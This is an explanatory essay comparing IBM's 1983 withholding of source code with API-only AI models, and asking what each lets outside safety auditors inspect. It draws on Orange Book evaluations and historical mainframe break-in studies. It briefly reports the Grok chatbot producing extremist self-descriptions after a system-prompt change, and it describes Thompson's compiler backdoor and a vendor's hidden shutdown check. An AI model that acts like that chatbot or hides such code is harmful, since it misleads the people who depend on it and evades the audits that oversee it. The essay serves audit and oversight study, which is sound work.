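# Object-Code-Only Software and API-Only AI Models: What Withheld Internals Mean for Outside Safety Audits

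## What outsiders can see of a program and of an AI model

Object-code-only software is software whose maker sells the form a computer runs but withholds the source code, the form programmers read and write. The term comes from IBM, which announced in February 1983 that it would ship selected new programs to customers without their source code. An API-only AI model runs on the developer's own computers, and customers send it requests over a network and get answers back without ever receiving the model. Many of the leading AI models are sold only this way. In both cases, anyone who wants to check safety independently has to look for dangerous faults in something whose internals the maker keeps private. Whether IBM's practice is a sound precedent for that of the AI companies depends first on what each one withholds.

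### Source code and object code

Programmers write source code in languages such as C, using words and symbols that people can read. A processor runs only machine instructions, which are short patterns of ones and zeros, so a program called a compiler translates the source code into those instructions. The result is object code, often called a binary.

Take one line from an imaginary billing program, with a programmer's comment at the end:

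```
total = price + discount;   /* both in cents */
```

The line contains a mistake. A shop subtracts a discount, and anyone who can read the words will notice. Now suppose that the program runs on a 64-bit Arm processor, the kind in most phones, and that the compiler has already put the price in a storage slot called w0 and the discount in one called w1. It can then turn the whole line into a single instruction, written here in hexadecimal:

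```
0B010000
```

A disassembler converts machine instructions into short readable codes. For this one it gives `add w0, w0, w1`, meaning "add the contents of w0 and w1 and put the result in w0". That is all the processor needs, but the names, the comment and any sign that the numbers are sums of money are gone. The evidence of the mistake is gone too, because the correct line `total = price + tax;` can compile to the same four bytes.

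Real programs lose more than this. *DeCompCert* (2026) presents a decompiler, a tool that goes beyond disassembly and tries to reconstruct something like source code. In its example, a small C function, x + y survives only as an addition over unnamed slots, a test for whether x is zero becomes a jump with the condition reversed, and a call to another function becomes a plain jump that the analyst has to recognise as a call. Compilers also copy the body of one function into another to save time. According to *Behavioral Containment* (2026), a single function in the object code can therefore contain pieces of several source functions, and where the vendor has removed the function names, the decompiler assigns labels such as FUN_0013a1f0.

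Many different source texts can produce the same object code, so no tool can determine for certain which one the programmer wrote. *A Systematic Survey of Decompilation* (2026) describes the realistic aim as a readable program that behaves like the original. Analysts use recovered code to look for security holes and analyze malware, two of the uses listed in *SoK* (2026), a review of how well language models decompile code. Reading object code is slow and expensive, but anyone with a copy can do it.

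### Training, weights and the API

Unlike a program, an AI model reaches its finished form through training. Suppose a model has only one number in it, a weight w, which it multiplies by its input, and the developer wants the answer 6 when the input is 2. The weight starts at 1, so the first answer is 2. Training code measures the error as the square of the gap, (2w − 6)². It then calculates the gradient, which is the rate at which the error changes as w changes. Here the gradient is 4(2w − 6), which equals −16 at w = 1. The code moves w a small step in the direction that shrinks the error, then repeats the process. With a step size of 0.1, the weight goes from 1 to 2.6, then to 2.92, then to 2.984, getting closer to 3. A copy the developer saves along the way, say at 2.92, is called a checkpoint.

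Nobody wrote down "multiply by three", and the finished weight does not show which example produced it, since an example pairing 1 with 3 would have pulled w towards the same value. A person can still read the rule off a single weight. But commercial models have billions of weights, with trillions on the way (Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, *Untangling AI Openness*, 2026), and a person cannot simply read the rules off the numbers. The reason, according to Olah's *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* (2022), is that a weight describes how one internal signal affects a later one, so it means nothing until somebody has worked out what both signals stand for.

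To put a model into service, the developer surrounds the weights with other parts. Ordinary source code runs the calculation. A system prompt, which is a standing instruction in plain language, goes before whatever the user types. Filters may block some requests and some answers. Customers send requests to this whole assembly and receive its answers through an API, or application programming interface. A customer of the one-weight model who sent 2 would get back 5.968. That reply fits a model that multiplies by 2.984, but it also fits one that adds 3.968. A few more requests would show which it was for so small a model, but a language model has far too many possible inputs for anyone to try them all.

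### Five arrangements

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) defines black-box access as the ability to choose inputs and study the outputs. White-box access is full access to the system, which lets an auditor inspect its weights, gradients and activations (the internal values it computes while handling an input) and fine-tune it (train it further). Grey-box access covers everything in between, such as seeing the probabilities that a model assigns to possible next words. The paper treats development records, such as training data, training code and internal test results, separately, as outside-the-box access. This separation is useful because an auditor needs the records to examine the training data and access to the model to run tests.

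| Arrangement | What an outsider holds | What the outsider can do | What the maker keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source supplied | The readable program, usually with object code | Read it, change it, rebuild it and run it | Design papers, internal test results, fault records |
| Object code only | A complete working copy of the program | Run it privately, disassemble it, trace it, alter it | The source code and its comments, and the same records |
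| Open weights | A complete copy of the weights, usually with code to run them | Run the model privately, study its internal values, fine-tune it | Usually the training data, training code and internal test results |
| API-only | The answers to the outsider's own requests | Test by asking, for as long as the service lasts | The weights, the filters, often the system prompt, and the records |
| Internal use only | Nothing except what the developer publishes | Read the publications | Everything else |

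Casper and colleagues liken black-box testing to judging software without reading or modifying its source code, but an API customer has less access than this comparison suggests. Although IBM's customers could not read the source of an object-code-only program, they had a copy of the program itself. They could keep it, repeat a test a year later on exactly the same bytes, compare a new release with the old one, and disassemble any part that looked suspicious. API customers can do none of this because they never receive a copy of the model. The developer can change the model or withdraw it, so a repeated test may run on a different model.

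Time-sharing services from the same era are a better match. From the 1960s, companies rented out time on large computers, which customers reached by telephone line from a terminal. A customer who used one of the owner's programs this way saw its inputs and outputs. The match is still partial, since many customers ran their own programs.

### What would count as a model's source code?

IBM withheld source code, but the equivalent for an AI model is harder to identify, and people who care a great deal about source code have argued over it for years. This is partly because a program's source code serves several purposes. Programmers edit it, the compiler builds the product from it, and a reader can learn from it what the program will do. In AI, these purposes are served by different things or not at all.

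The weights are one candidate for a model's source code. Andrej Karpathy, who has worked at OpenAI and Tesla, calls neural networks "Software 2.0". Full Stack Deep Learning's *Andrej Karpathy (Tesla)* (2019) summarises his view that the weights are the program, written in a language unfriendly to humans, and that optimisation does most of the coding while people label the data. Engineering practice gives this some support, because engineers commonly adapt a finished model by fine-tuning its weights. But it is odd to call the weights source code when their own programmers cannot read them, and Olah's note compares them to a compiled binary instead. IBM now also says that AI models consist of huge arrays of numbers, not source code, in an article about vLLM-Hook, its tool for inspecting and steering a model's internal operations. The tool works only on open-weight models.

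If the weights are the binary, the source ought to be whatever went into making them. Debian, a volunteer project that produces a free operating system, took up this argument in April 2025. Its *General Resolution* (2025) included a proposal that a model released without its original training data or program should fail the project's free-software guidelines. The supporting text compares a model to the text editor Emacs, arguing that training data is the source of a model because training software turns it into the model, just as a compiler turns the source file emacs.c into the Emacs binary. The text adds that fine-tuning can adjust a model, but changing how it splits text into units or improving its architecture requires the data and the training software. In May the proposer withdrew the motion, writing in Debian's *withdrawing Proposal A* (2025) that the community was "underprepared"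 to vote.

The most prominent attempt at an answer had come the previous October, when the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open source software, published version 1.0 of a definition for AI. Its older definition requires source code in the form a programmer would prefer for making changes. For a model, the Initiative decided that this form consists of the parameters (weights included), the complete code for training and running the system, and "data information", a description detailed enough for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. It does not have to include all the training data. The Initiative's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions* justifies this partly on practical grounds, since the law often forbids sharing medical records and other private data, and partly on the grounds that models differ from software such as the Linux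 kernel. People wrote the kernel's source code and can study it, and anyone can reliably rebuild the binary from it, whereas training is hard to repeat reliably even for the people who first did it, and the resulting behaviour is often unpredictable.

Critics thought the Initiative had given up something essential. Kühn (2024), in *Open Source AI Definition Erodes the Meaning of “Open Source”*, objected that the public cannot reproduce the systems without the training sets, and that the Initiative had shaped its definition so that existing systems could pass. Schneier (2024), in *AI Industry is Trying to Subvert the Definition of “Open Source AI”*, suggested calling such releases "open weights" instead. FOSS Force (2025) went back to two early critics, Amanda Brock and Bruce Perens, and found that neither had changed their mind. Brock thinks openness makes sense only for separate components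 such as data, software and weights. Nobel and colleagues take a similar position and divide an AI system into eight components. Kühn admits to not knowing where the line should fall and expects a reasonable answer to take at least a decade.

A model may have no source code at all. *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*, a talk by Olah to other researchers, compares two ways of making software. Ordinary engineers write down a goal, write source code and compile it, whereas the builders of a neural network set a training objective and go straight to the weights, with nothing like source code in between. Mechanistic interpretability, Olah's field, tries to produce an equivalent of source code by working backwards from the weights. It has succeeded on small pieces. In one image-recognition network, researchers understood the units that detect curves well enough to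 rebuild that part by hand. But Olah expects a whole network to be harder to reverse-engineer than the Linux kernel, and warns that much of what a network represents is spread across its units in overlapping patterns, so unknown behaviour could still appear suddenly.

The readable parts of an AI system do not make up for the parts outsiders cannot read. Nobel and colleagues recount that in 2025 xAI used the system prompt to tell its chatbot Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims if it could substantiate them. Within days Grok was calling itself "MechaHitler". Anyone could have read the instruction, but they could not have predicted this behavior from it.

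For a safety audit, Olah's account seems the right one. A developer would need the training data and code to rebuild the model, and an engineer adjusts the weights, but an auditor wants source code mainly to find out what a system will do, and no document shows that for a model. IBM withheld source code that its own programmers read every day, whereas an AI company that keeps its weights private withholds numbers that its own staff cannot simply read either. Outsiders therefore lose mainly the chance to experiment on the weights. The company's development records are different because its staff can read them.

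A web search found no published comparison between IBM's 1983 policy and API-only AI, though one search is weak evidence that none exists. The closest match is a blog post by Muffett, which compares current efforts to secure model weights with the history of the Unix operating system, once closely guarded and later a commodity. The post discusses whether such control can last, but not what auditors lose while it does. A Lawfare article about model weights cites a case over encryption software in which a US appeals court protected source code as expression because cryptographers use it to convey ideas. The court expressly left open whether object code is protected.

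### Customers, appointed evaluators and the public

All five arrangements describe what a maker normally hands over. The same maker can give a few chosen people much more, so what outsiders can see depends on which group they belong to.

Customers inspect what their contract delivers, for their own purposes and at their own expense. Appointed evaluators are chosen by the developer or a public authority and usually have a duty of confidentiality. They may read source code that customers never see. They may also be able to run any process on a model without being able to copy its weights, which Casper and colleagues call de facto white-box access. Public inspection is open to academics, journalists and anyone else with the skill and time. Nobody chooses these inspectors or can stop them from publishing, but they can inspect only what is on general release.

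Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, divide auditors by who pays them. In their terms, an external auditor works for the company under a contract that typically fixes the audit's scope, whereas a third-party auditor, such as a regulator or a newspaper, does not work for the company. An appointed evaluator can be either, and two evaluators with identical access may differ in how free they are to choose their questions.

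A policy towards one of these groups does not determine the policy towards the others. IBM's announcement concerned customers, so by itself it is not evidence of what a government laboratory could see. Similarly, a company that sells its model only through an API may or may not open the weights to an evaluator. Cen and Alur argue that black-box access is the least any auditor should have. It is cheap, the same test works on different systems, and the results directly show how the system under test behaves, although they cannot show whether the developer followed good practice. An API gives roughly that minimum to anyone with an account. If a developer uses a model only internally, the public cannot query it, and only outsiders the developer lets in can test it.

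## IBM's 1983 announcement and its customers' response

Before 1983, IBM's customers could read most of the software that ran their computers, and many of them changed it. IBM supplied programs with its machines and covered the cost in the hardware price. The Computer History Museum's *Oral History of Hugh Williams and Burton Grad* (1985) records the memories of two members of the IBM task force that ended this arrangement. IBM's divisions wrote some of the free programs in its catalogue, and its branch offices wrote others for particular customers. Customers also sent in their own programs, which IBM passed on to everyone else for free.

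IBM's free programs made it hard for other firms to sell software. *intangible machines*, a scholarly chapter on the period, quotes a complaint from Applied Data Research, whose program Autoflow drew flowcharts automatically. The firm's lawyer argued that IBM had destroyed the market for Autoflow by giving away a rival program. In June 1969 IBM began to charge separately for some programs. Williams says the main aim was to avoid an antitrust suit from the US Justice Department, and is sure that IBM would have waited another five years if it could. Operating systems stayed free until the late 1970s. As Williams remembers it, IBM neither copyrighted nor licensed them until it began charging for them. The licences mattered later because they let IBM set rules for what customers could do with a program.

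IBM continued to supply source code after it began charging for software. Knight (1988), an IBM researcher who was not speaking for the company, wrote in the post *IBM policies on distribution of "source"* that IBM distributed source for most, if not all, of its mainframe products before 1983. The source could be awkward to use. Wolfskill (1988), in *Hamilton Group Announcement*, describes microfiche listings, which computers could not search, and tapes that held only part of the source. IBM also wrote much of MVS, its main operating system, in a private language called PL/S and refused to release the compiler. Customers could read the PL/S code but had to make their changes in the assembly language that the compiler produced from it, and IBM's next release could easily undo those changes. The Rand Corporation wrote a compatible compiler and announced it in 1976 at a meeting of SHARE, an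 association of customers with large IBM systems. IBM objected that the language was proprietary, and Rand agreed not to distribute the compiler.

Customers still benefited greatly from having the source code. *VM and the VM Community* (Varian, 1997) describes how they used the source of VM, an IBM operating system that makes one computer behave like several. Varian worked in Princeton University's computing office and belonged to the community she describes. One customer, Jim Best of Pratt & Whitney, wrote three lines of code that tripled the rate at which a system could move memory pages. Another, Robert Fisher of Texas Instruments, worked out why MVS ran so badly under VM, sometimes at 2 percent of its batch throughput when running directly on the hardware. IBM eventually built many of Fisher's suggestions into a product.

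### The terms of the announcement

IBM (1983) issued Announcement Letter 283-016 on February 8. It covered "selected new IBM licensed programs" and selected new versions of existing ones. For each program, IBM would decide what to supply besides the object code. The possible extras, which the letter calls licensed program materials, included machine-readable source code, microfiche and logic manuals, which explain a program's internal workings. The letter set out three ways of supplying a program:

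| Way of supply | Readable materials | What the customer could do with them |
|---|---|---|
| Without licensed program materials | None | Nothing to use; IBM promised user exits, if required, and diagnostic aids instead |
| With "Restricted Materials of IBM" | A selection chosen by IBM | Connect other programs to IBM's, modify IBM's program, find and fix problems |
| As before | The same as before | Much as before, but under the revised licence |

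IBM could also supply some modules of a program only as object code and others with source, which it might restrict. Source for the object-code-only modules would not be available "in any form".

A customer who suspected a particular security hole could fairly describe the search for it as finding and fixing a problem, which was a permitted use of restricted materials. Reviewing the source for any holes it might contain is harder to fit under the permitted uses. The letter does not mention such reviews, so IBM may not have had them in mind.

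Before choosing how to supply a program, IBM would check whether customers had adequate aids for noticing a fault and tracing it to the right component, and whether the program had enough user exits, if it needed any. A user exit is a point at which IBM's program pauses and runs a routine written by the customer. Suppose a computing centre wants to hold every print job longer than 500 pages until the evening. If the print program has an exit when a job arrives, it can pass the page count to the centre's routine. The routine returns "hold" or "print", and IBM's program acts on the answer. The centre's programmers need to know only what data their routine will receive and what it must return.

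If IBM provided no exit at that point, or one that did not pass on the page count, the centre could not add its rule this way. Exits are also of little use for inspection, because they give the customer the data IBM chose to hand over but do not show the code that runs before and after the exit. IBM expected the exits and diagnostic aids to make its software easier to service and "reduce the requirement for customer modifications".

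In the letter, IBM also announced changes to the licence for all its licensed programs, including those that came with source code. The new licence prohibited decompiling and disassembling, which the letter calls reverse compilation and reverse assembly. AI companies' terms of use contain similar bans. The new terms took effect automatically for existing customers on September 1, 1983, but anyone who ordered a program with restricted materials before that date had to accept them earlier.

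Materials already available from IBM's program distribution centre were exempt. A site that stayed on an old release could therefore keep using that release's source code, although the code became, with each new release, a less reliable guide to IBM's current software.

### What customers kept

IBM withdrew source code product by product, not all at once in 1983. Its letter that year listed ten announced programs, including new versions of MVS, and said only that they would contain some restricted materials. It named no program as object-code-only. Knight remembers SQL/DS, a database product for VM, as a major early case, announced at about the same time as the policy. VM/PC, a version of VM for a personal computer, followed within months, according to Varian. Five years later, Wolfskill was still describing the policy as one for new components. IBM sometimes did the opposite, as in 1987,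 when it released an internet networking product for VM with complete source code, which universities used to extend the product.

Customers could still inspect the program without its source because they had a working copy. In 1984 Serge Goldstein, a colleague of Varian's at Princeton, wrote TRACK, a tool for finding faults in a running VM system. Varian says that it turned its users into experts.

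Skilled programmers could also alter object code directly. Fisher once found that a single machine instruction in an IBM operating system was using about 15 percent of the processor just to set a storage slot to zero, and replaced it with one that did the same job but used less processor time. Later in the 1980s Al Bruckert, a programmer at IBM's Kingston laboratory, patched the object files of an IBM program called ISPF without having its source code. This got ISPF running, though poorly, on a new version of CMS, the part of VM in which users typed commands and ran programs. As an IBM employee, Bruckert did not have to worry about the customer licence. A customer attempting the same thing would probably have had to disassemble the program first, which was a breach of contract from September 1983.

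### Why IBM closed its source code

IBM gave its reason in one sentence of the letter, promising "increased protection of IBM's programming investment and technology". According to an attendee's notes from a SHARE meeting five years later, *Session S987* (1988), IBM wanted to protect its trade secrets and stop customers' systems programmers from modifying its software. The second motive fits the hope for fewer modifications that IBM expressed in the letter. It also has an ordinary engineering explanation, since a fix IBM writes for its own version of a program may not work on a version a customer has changed.

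Other users suspected that money and legal risk influenced IBM's decision. Paul W. (2022) recalls that IBM was delighted to find it could sell software it used to give away, and suggests that a company charging for software does not want to be liable when customers modify it. He was writing almost forty years later, and some of his account is doubtful. He says that a consent decree forced IBM to separate software from hardware in the 1970s, whereas Williams and Grad, who worked on the decision, describe IBM acting in 1969 to head off a lawsuit. His recollection is better evidence of what users believed than of what IBM's managers thought.

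Competition from makers of compatible machines is a more plausible motive, although the letter does not mention it. Companies such as Amdahl sold computers that could run IBM's operating systems. While those systems were free and unlicensed, IBM was in effect paying to develop software for its competitors' hardware. A competitor with the source code could also study how the software used the machine. IBM had refused to release its PL/S compiler because it feared giving these companies an advantage. In 2005, Morris also mentioned pressure from the clone makers, but as something that gave IBM an opportunity to charge for software. That is a slightly different point, so the evidence for this motive remains circumstantial.

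Some people trace closed-source software to a court ruling from the same year, *Apple v. Franklin*. Franklin Computer Corporation sold an Apple II-compatible computer and had copied large parts of Apple's built-in software and operating system. Franklin's disks still contained the word "Applesoft" and the name of an Apple programmer, James Huston. Franklin admitted the copying but argued, among other things, that anyone could freely copy a program that existed only in machine-readable form. In July 1982 a district court refused to order Franklin to stop. The US Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit reversed on August 30, 1983, holding that copyright protects object code and can protect operating systems. It returned a remaining question to the lower court, and the companies settled.

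The ruling cannot have caused IBM's announcement, which came more than six months earlier. The ruling came two days before IBM's new licence terms took effect, and it made selling object code alone less risky. But copyright also protected source code, so it does not explain why IBM withheld the source. Copyright stops people from copying a program's text but not from learning its ideas, which are much easier to learn from source code. The wish to keep trade secrets therefore explains the policy better than the ruling does.

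### SHARE's campaign

IBM's customers had some warning. In 1976 IBM for the first time turned down a formal request from SHARE about VM source, and by August 1982 it was discussing with SHARE the idea of supplying only object code. According to Varian, most people in the VM community expected IBM to realise how unwise this was.

Knight was in the audience at a SHARE meeting in 1983 when IBM said it would move towards object code. The listeners were mostly people who supported systems at customers' sites, and they seemed so hostile that Knight was glad not to be on the podium. Buttons went round with the slogan "When Source is Outlawed, Only Outlaws will have Source". The joke, adapted from the American gun debate, contains a reasonable security argument. A licence can stop an honest customer from disassembling a program, but it will hardly deter someone who already plans to break into the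 system. Knight does not report anyone making that argument at the meeting.

SHARE's VM Group spent two years trying to change IBM's mind, then presented a formal White Paper in February 1985. The group tried to be reasonable and businesslike, and ended by asking IBM "not to kill the goose that lays the golden eggs". IBM did not reply. SHARE's European counterpart also campaigned.

By 1988 SHARE had created "a veritable multitude of committees and task forces", according to *Session S987*. Their latest effort was a survey of how satisfied member sites were with various aspects of IBM's products, and SHARE released the results that August. Users most wanted source code for MVS, DFP (which managed stored data), and IMS and CICS (which handled databases and transactions). They cared least about Assembler H, because they were satisfied with its performance and never looked at its source. The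 attendee gives no figures, and thought the survey was irrelevant because IBM ought to give paying customers what they wanted.

The Assembler H result suggests that customers wanted source mainly for programs that caused them trouble. A security auditor would instead start with the program that had the most control over the system, even if it had run for years without a complaint.

### Repair, modification and security

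Customers wanted source code mainly for practical reasons. *Session S987* lists making up for IBM's poor documentation and modifying the code. Morris says that IBM insisted its defined interfaces gave customers everything they needed, but that customers could no longer debug the products. He also recalls a remark, possibly Varian's, that IBM had fired its most productive support staff, the customers who worked for it unpaid.

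Varian's history records many such complaints. VM/PC was slow, and some of its functions were wrong or missing. Users could not correct or work around these faults without source, and the product failed. Each change to the online help system seemed to make it worse while leaving customers with less source to repair it. As more of CMS became object-code-only, sites faced long and expensive waits for IBM to fix bugs they would otherwise have fixed themselves. None of these complaints is about checking whether the software was secure.

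SHARE had a security project, which in 1983 held sessions on subjects such as access controls for VM and data flows across borders. None of the session titles mentioned source code. Titles are weak evidence of what members discussed, but these are consistent with the other evidence. Source code can help a security audit. If a customer compiles a program from source on its own system, an auditor can confirm that the source matches the installed object code, then read it to see what the program will do to the customer's data. Neither Varian nor the 1988 notes report SHARE making this kind of argument. Government evaluators did get source code for security reviews during the same period.

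Customers may have trusted IBM's promises instead. IBM's *zOS Systems Integrity* describes a commitment, first issued for MVS in 1973, to design the system so that unauthorised programs could not bypass its security controls. In the original statement, IBM said it knew of no holes in MVS and would fix any that customers reported, but it did not claim that none existed. With this commitment in place, SHARE's security project concentrated on other requirements, such as a common way to identify users. The promise still depended on someone finding and reporting each hole, and holes are much easier to find with the source code.

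VM's users also knew that outsiders could attack their system. In 1976 IBM's technical journal published a study of how to penetrate VM. IBM scheduled a session on the study at SHARE, then cancelled it, saying the researchers had nothing more to say. The audience found this funny. But this happened seven years before the new policy, and Varian does not connect the two.

IBM's own staff caused the closest thing to a security scandal, around 1989. Two IBM laboratories, at Endicott and Kingston in New York State, had been developing competing versions of VM, and relations between them were very bad. Endicott shipped a release of CMS that checked, early in startup, whether it was running on top of a control program from Kingston. If so, it issued a reset command and shut itself down. The check was in a module called DMSINI, which Endicott had made object-code-only "to cover their tracks", as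 Varian puts it. Customers found out and protested on VMSHARE, the VM community's electronic conference. Within three weeks of the first complaint, IBM had released several fixes, one of which restored the source for DMSINI and another module.

In this case, withholding source had helped someone at the vendor hide hostile code in a program that customers relied on, which is what a security auditor would worry about. Customers still discovered the code without being given the source, but the failure was obvious because the code took effect whenever someone started that release of CMS on a Kingston system. If the trigger had been a rare date or an unusual command, the code could have gone unnoticed for years. Varian does not explain how customers traced the failure to DMSINI.

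Source code protects users only if someone reads it. In December 1987 a program called CHRISTMA EXEC spread from university networks into IBM's internal one. It was a plain-text script, so anyone who received it could have read it before running it. In a comment inside the file, the programmer wrote that browsing it was "no fun at all" and suggested just typing CHRISTMAS. By the next morning some systems had received as many as 20,000 copies, and whole countries had disconnected from IBM's network to protect themselves. According to rumour, only two of the copies that came in through the gateway were run inside IBM.

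### Source access after the 1980s

Varian believes IBM and its customers lost "opportunity after opportunity" because of the policy. Her best evidence is that in the late 1980s, software companies were reluctant to move products that extended the operating system onto a new version of VM that was mostly without source. The number of VM licences fits her view less well. It passed 10,000 by late 1985 and reached 20,000 in 1989, while the policy was spreading, but had fallen to 14,000 by 1997, after IBM had begun to relax the policy. These figures do not show customers abandoning VM because of object code, though too much else was changing in the computer market for them to be conclusive. Reliability also depended on more than access to source. VM's code improved greatly in the 1990s, which Varian attributes mainly to a smaller development group and a better assembler.

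During the 1990s IBM quietly moved a significant portion of VM back out of the object-code-only category. Varian welcomed this as a sign that IBM wanted a less antagonistic relationship with its customers, but in 1997 customers still could not compile the entire system. This was a nuisance for repair work and a more serious problem for anyone worried about hidden code. VM was a large system, of which DMSINI had been one module, and outsiders could check the modules that came with source but would still have to trust IBM about the others.

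IBM has since restricted information about security faults as well. Verified customers can register for details of security fixes on its mainframe security portal, which IBM describes in *system integrity*. Under the terms, this information is IBM Confidential and customers may use it only internally.

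## Government security evaluation of closed operating systems

Six months after IBM announced its object-code-only policy, the US government published rules that required appointed evaluators to analyse a vendor's source code before awarding the higher security ratings. The Department of Defense (1983) issued these rules, the Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria, on August 15. The document, called the Orange Book after its cover, set out a scale for rating how well a computer system protects classified and other sensitive information. To get a rating, a vendor submitted a product to what became the National Computer Security Center, part of the National Security Agency (NSA), and a government team examined it. In 1985 the department reissued the criteria as a military standard. According to the National Academies, this made them a requirement for defence systems, so companies that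 sold to the government had good reason to cooperate.

### From obvious flaws to source code

The scale has seven classes. Each keeps the requirements of the class below it and adds more, usually for both the protection a system must offer and the evidence evaluators must see. Most of this evidence concerns the trusted computing base, all the hardware and software that enforces security.

| Class | Protection added | Evidence added |
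|---|---|---|
| D | None: the system failed to reach a higher class | None |
| C1 | Passwords, and limits on who can open which file | The vendor's security test plan and results; a check for obvious ways round the controls |
| C2 | A log of what each user does; no leftover data in reused storage | A search for obvious flaws |
| B1 | Secrecy labels that ordinary users cannot override | A model of the security rules; analysis of design documents, source code and object code |
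| B2 | Label rules for everything in the system; limits on covert channels | A formal model; a detailed specification; attempts to break in |
| B3 | Lists that shut named people out of a file | A trusted computing base simple enough to analyse thoroughly |
| A1 | No new functions | A formal specification, with proofs that it matches the model |

A covert channel leaks information through something that two programs share. *A Taxonomy of Computer Program Security Flaws* (Landwehr, Bull and colleagues, 1994) gives an example from a high-security version of IBM's VM. A program holding secret data could send a 1 by using its full turn on the processor and a 0 by giving up the turn early. A program without clearance could read the message by timing its own turns.

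The step from C2 to B1 matters most for an outside audit. At C2, the Department of Defense (1985) asks testers to confirm that the security features work as documented and to make "a search for obvious flaws", such as a way into the password data. A team can do this with object code and manuals. At B1, people "who thoroughly understand the specific implementation" must thoroughly analyse and test its "design documentation, source code, and object code". They must look for every flaw that would let an outside program read, change or delete data against the rules, or stop the system from responding to other users. The vendor must remove or neutralise whatever they find, and the team then tests again.

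The extra evidence matters most for faults that, unlike the hostile check in CMS, have rare triggers. Suppose a login program accepts any password on February 29. Testers who try thousands of wrong passwords in June will see it refuse them all, but someone who reads the source code has a good chance of noticing the date.

Reading the source code is not always enough either. When the US Air Force bought Multics, a time-sharing operating system that later became the first to earn a B2 rating, it insisted on source code for everything. According to Multicians, a website about the system's history, this let the Air Force, at least in theory, recompile the whole system and inspect every line. Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, explained in a 1984 lecture why such an inspection does not guarantee security. Someone can alter a compiler so that it adds a secret password whenever it compiles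 the login program, and copies both of these behaviors into any new version of the compiler it compiles. They can then delete the alteration from the compiler's source code. Newly compiled login programs will still accept the secret password, even though every source file looks clean. Because the back door exists only in the object code, evaluators have good reason to examine the object code as well as the source.

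### Break-in studies of IBM mainframes

Researchers were already looking for security holes in mainframe operating systems while IBM still generally supplied source code. Attanasio, Markstein and Phillips carried out the 1976 study of VM whose SHARE session IBM cancelled. The holes they found involved input and output, according to Landwehr and colleagues. IBM mainframes handle input and output through channels, small separate computers that can read and write anywhere in main memory. When an operating system running under VM needed to use a disk, it wrote a short program for the channel. VM checked and translated that program before the channel ran it.

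VM checked each channel program from the top, as if each word could have only one meaning. But commands varied in length, and a program could jump backwards into the middle of a long one, so that the channel read the second half of that command as a new command. A user could therefore write a channel program that passed this check but took complete control of the system when the channel ran it.

Another hole came from VM's compatibility with OS/360, an older IBM system whose channel programs changed themselves while running. To support these programs, VM let the channel run parts of them directly from the user's own memory. An attacker could imitate such a program, change the commands at the last moment, and overwrite parts of VM itself. Both holes depend on assumptions inside VM and are much easier to find by reading its code than by trying channel programs at random. The researchers left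 out the details of a third hole.

Inexperienced people could also do this kind of work if they had the code. *A Penetration Analysis of the Michigan Terminal System* (Hebbard et al., 1980) describes a student project on an operating system that the University of Michigan had written for IBM mainframes. The students understood operating systems but had no formal experience of breaking into them. They had full code listings and wrote up every flaw they suspected, whether or not it proved real. One flaw was a rare sequence of instructions that sent the system into an endless loop.

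The evaluators followed the flaw hypothesis method, which its inventor describes in a guide for the US Navy (Weissman, 1995, in *Handbook for the Computer Security Certification of Trusted Systems*). A team first studies the design and lists possible flaws, then ranks them by how likely and how damaging each one is. It checks most of them on paper against the code and runs live tests on only a few. When it confirms a flaw, it looks for others of the same type. Weissman estimates that one person can assess 10 to 20 suspected flaws a month, and recommends a team of about four for no more than six months because the work is exhausting. Over the full six months, four people would assess 240 to 480 suspected flaws, which is a substantial search of a large operating system but far from a complete one.

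The method could also produce results quickly. Weissman cites a 1976 study that found more than twenty holes in an early release of MVS in less than ten hours of work. Three years earlier, IBM had said it knew of no holes in MVS.

### The evaluation of MVS

In April 1989 the NSA began analysing the design of eight IBM programs. They included MVS and DFP, two of the products whose source code SHARE's members most wanted, and RACF, which controls who may open which file. The National Computer Security Center's *Final Evaluation Report IBM MVS/ESA* (1990) names seven evaluators, from the centre and from the Aerospace Corporation in California.

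IBM wanted a B1 rating, so the system had to enforce secrecy labels. Suppose an analyst is working at the level Secret in the category "submarines". RACF lets the analyst read a Confidential file about submarines but not change it, because the analyst could then copy secret text into a file that people with lower clearance can open. It blocks all access to a Secret file about satellites.

During design analysis, the evaluators studied documents and information from IBM and made little use of the system itself. They then wrote an assessment that only IBM and the NSA could read, because it contained proprietary information. In March and June 1990 they tested the system at an IBM site. They built it from IBM's installation materials, ran it on several hardware configurations and carried out each of IBM's security test cases at least once. The centre awarded the B1 rating and published its final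 report on September 17, 1990, 17 months after design analysis began.

It is not clear how much source code the evaluators read. In the section on security testing, they quote the requirement to analyse source code and object code, describe only the runs of IBM's test cases, and conclude that MVS met the requirement. Elsewhere they list their sources of information as documentation, conversations with developers, testing and use of the system. They may well have read source code during design analysis, since a B1 rating depended on it, but the public cannot tell which modules they read or what they found.

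The case still shows that a vendor can withhold source code from customers and open it to an appointed evaluator. IBM was refusing its customers source code for a growing number of programs while it sought a rating whose rules required it to give that code to a government team. A bank that ran MVS could not do the B1 analysis itself. It could get only the government's opinion, based on evidence the bank was not allowed to see. Proposals for evaluators of AI models have also tied the depth of access to the level of assurance.

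The published report contains more than a rating. In over 170 pages, it explains how the protection mechanisms work and gives a verdict on each requirement. The evaluators found the system "particularly complex and, in some ways, obscure", and administrators needed 36 separate manuals to run it securely. The team had "mixed feelings" about IBM's testing, partly because people had to run the audit log tests by hand, which made it less likely that anyone would repeat them.

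### Weaknesses of the scheme

Evaluation was slow and depended heavily on the vendor. The MVS team waited a long time for answers to technical questions because different groups at IBM owned different products and nobody had technical charge of the whole. The evaluators could find what they needed in the documentation only because IBM had trained them extensively. Weissman recommends adding the vendor's staff to the team that tries to break in. This is sensible because they know the system best, but a team that learns a system from its makers may also overlook the same things they do.

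Outsiders also had to take the conclusions largely on trust. The MVS evaluators praised IBM for dealing with "all the problems which surfaced" during testing but did not say what the problems were. Weissman defends this kind of secrecy, arguing that a leak could kill a product. Publishing an unrepaired hole would also help attackers. In the procedure he describes, the vendor receives the detailed findings, managers at the organisation that will use the system receive a summary, and the public learns the rating.

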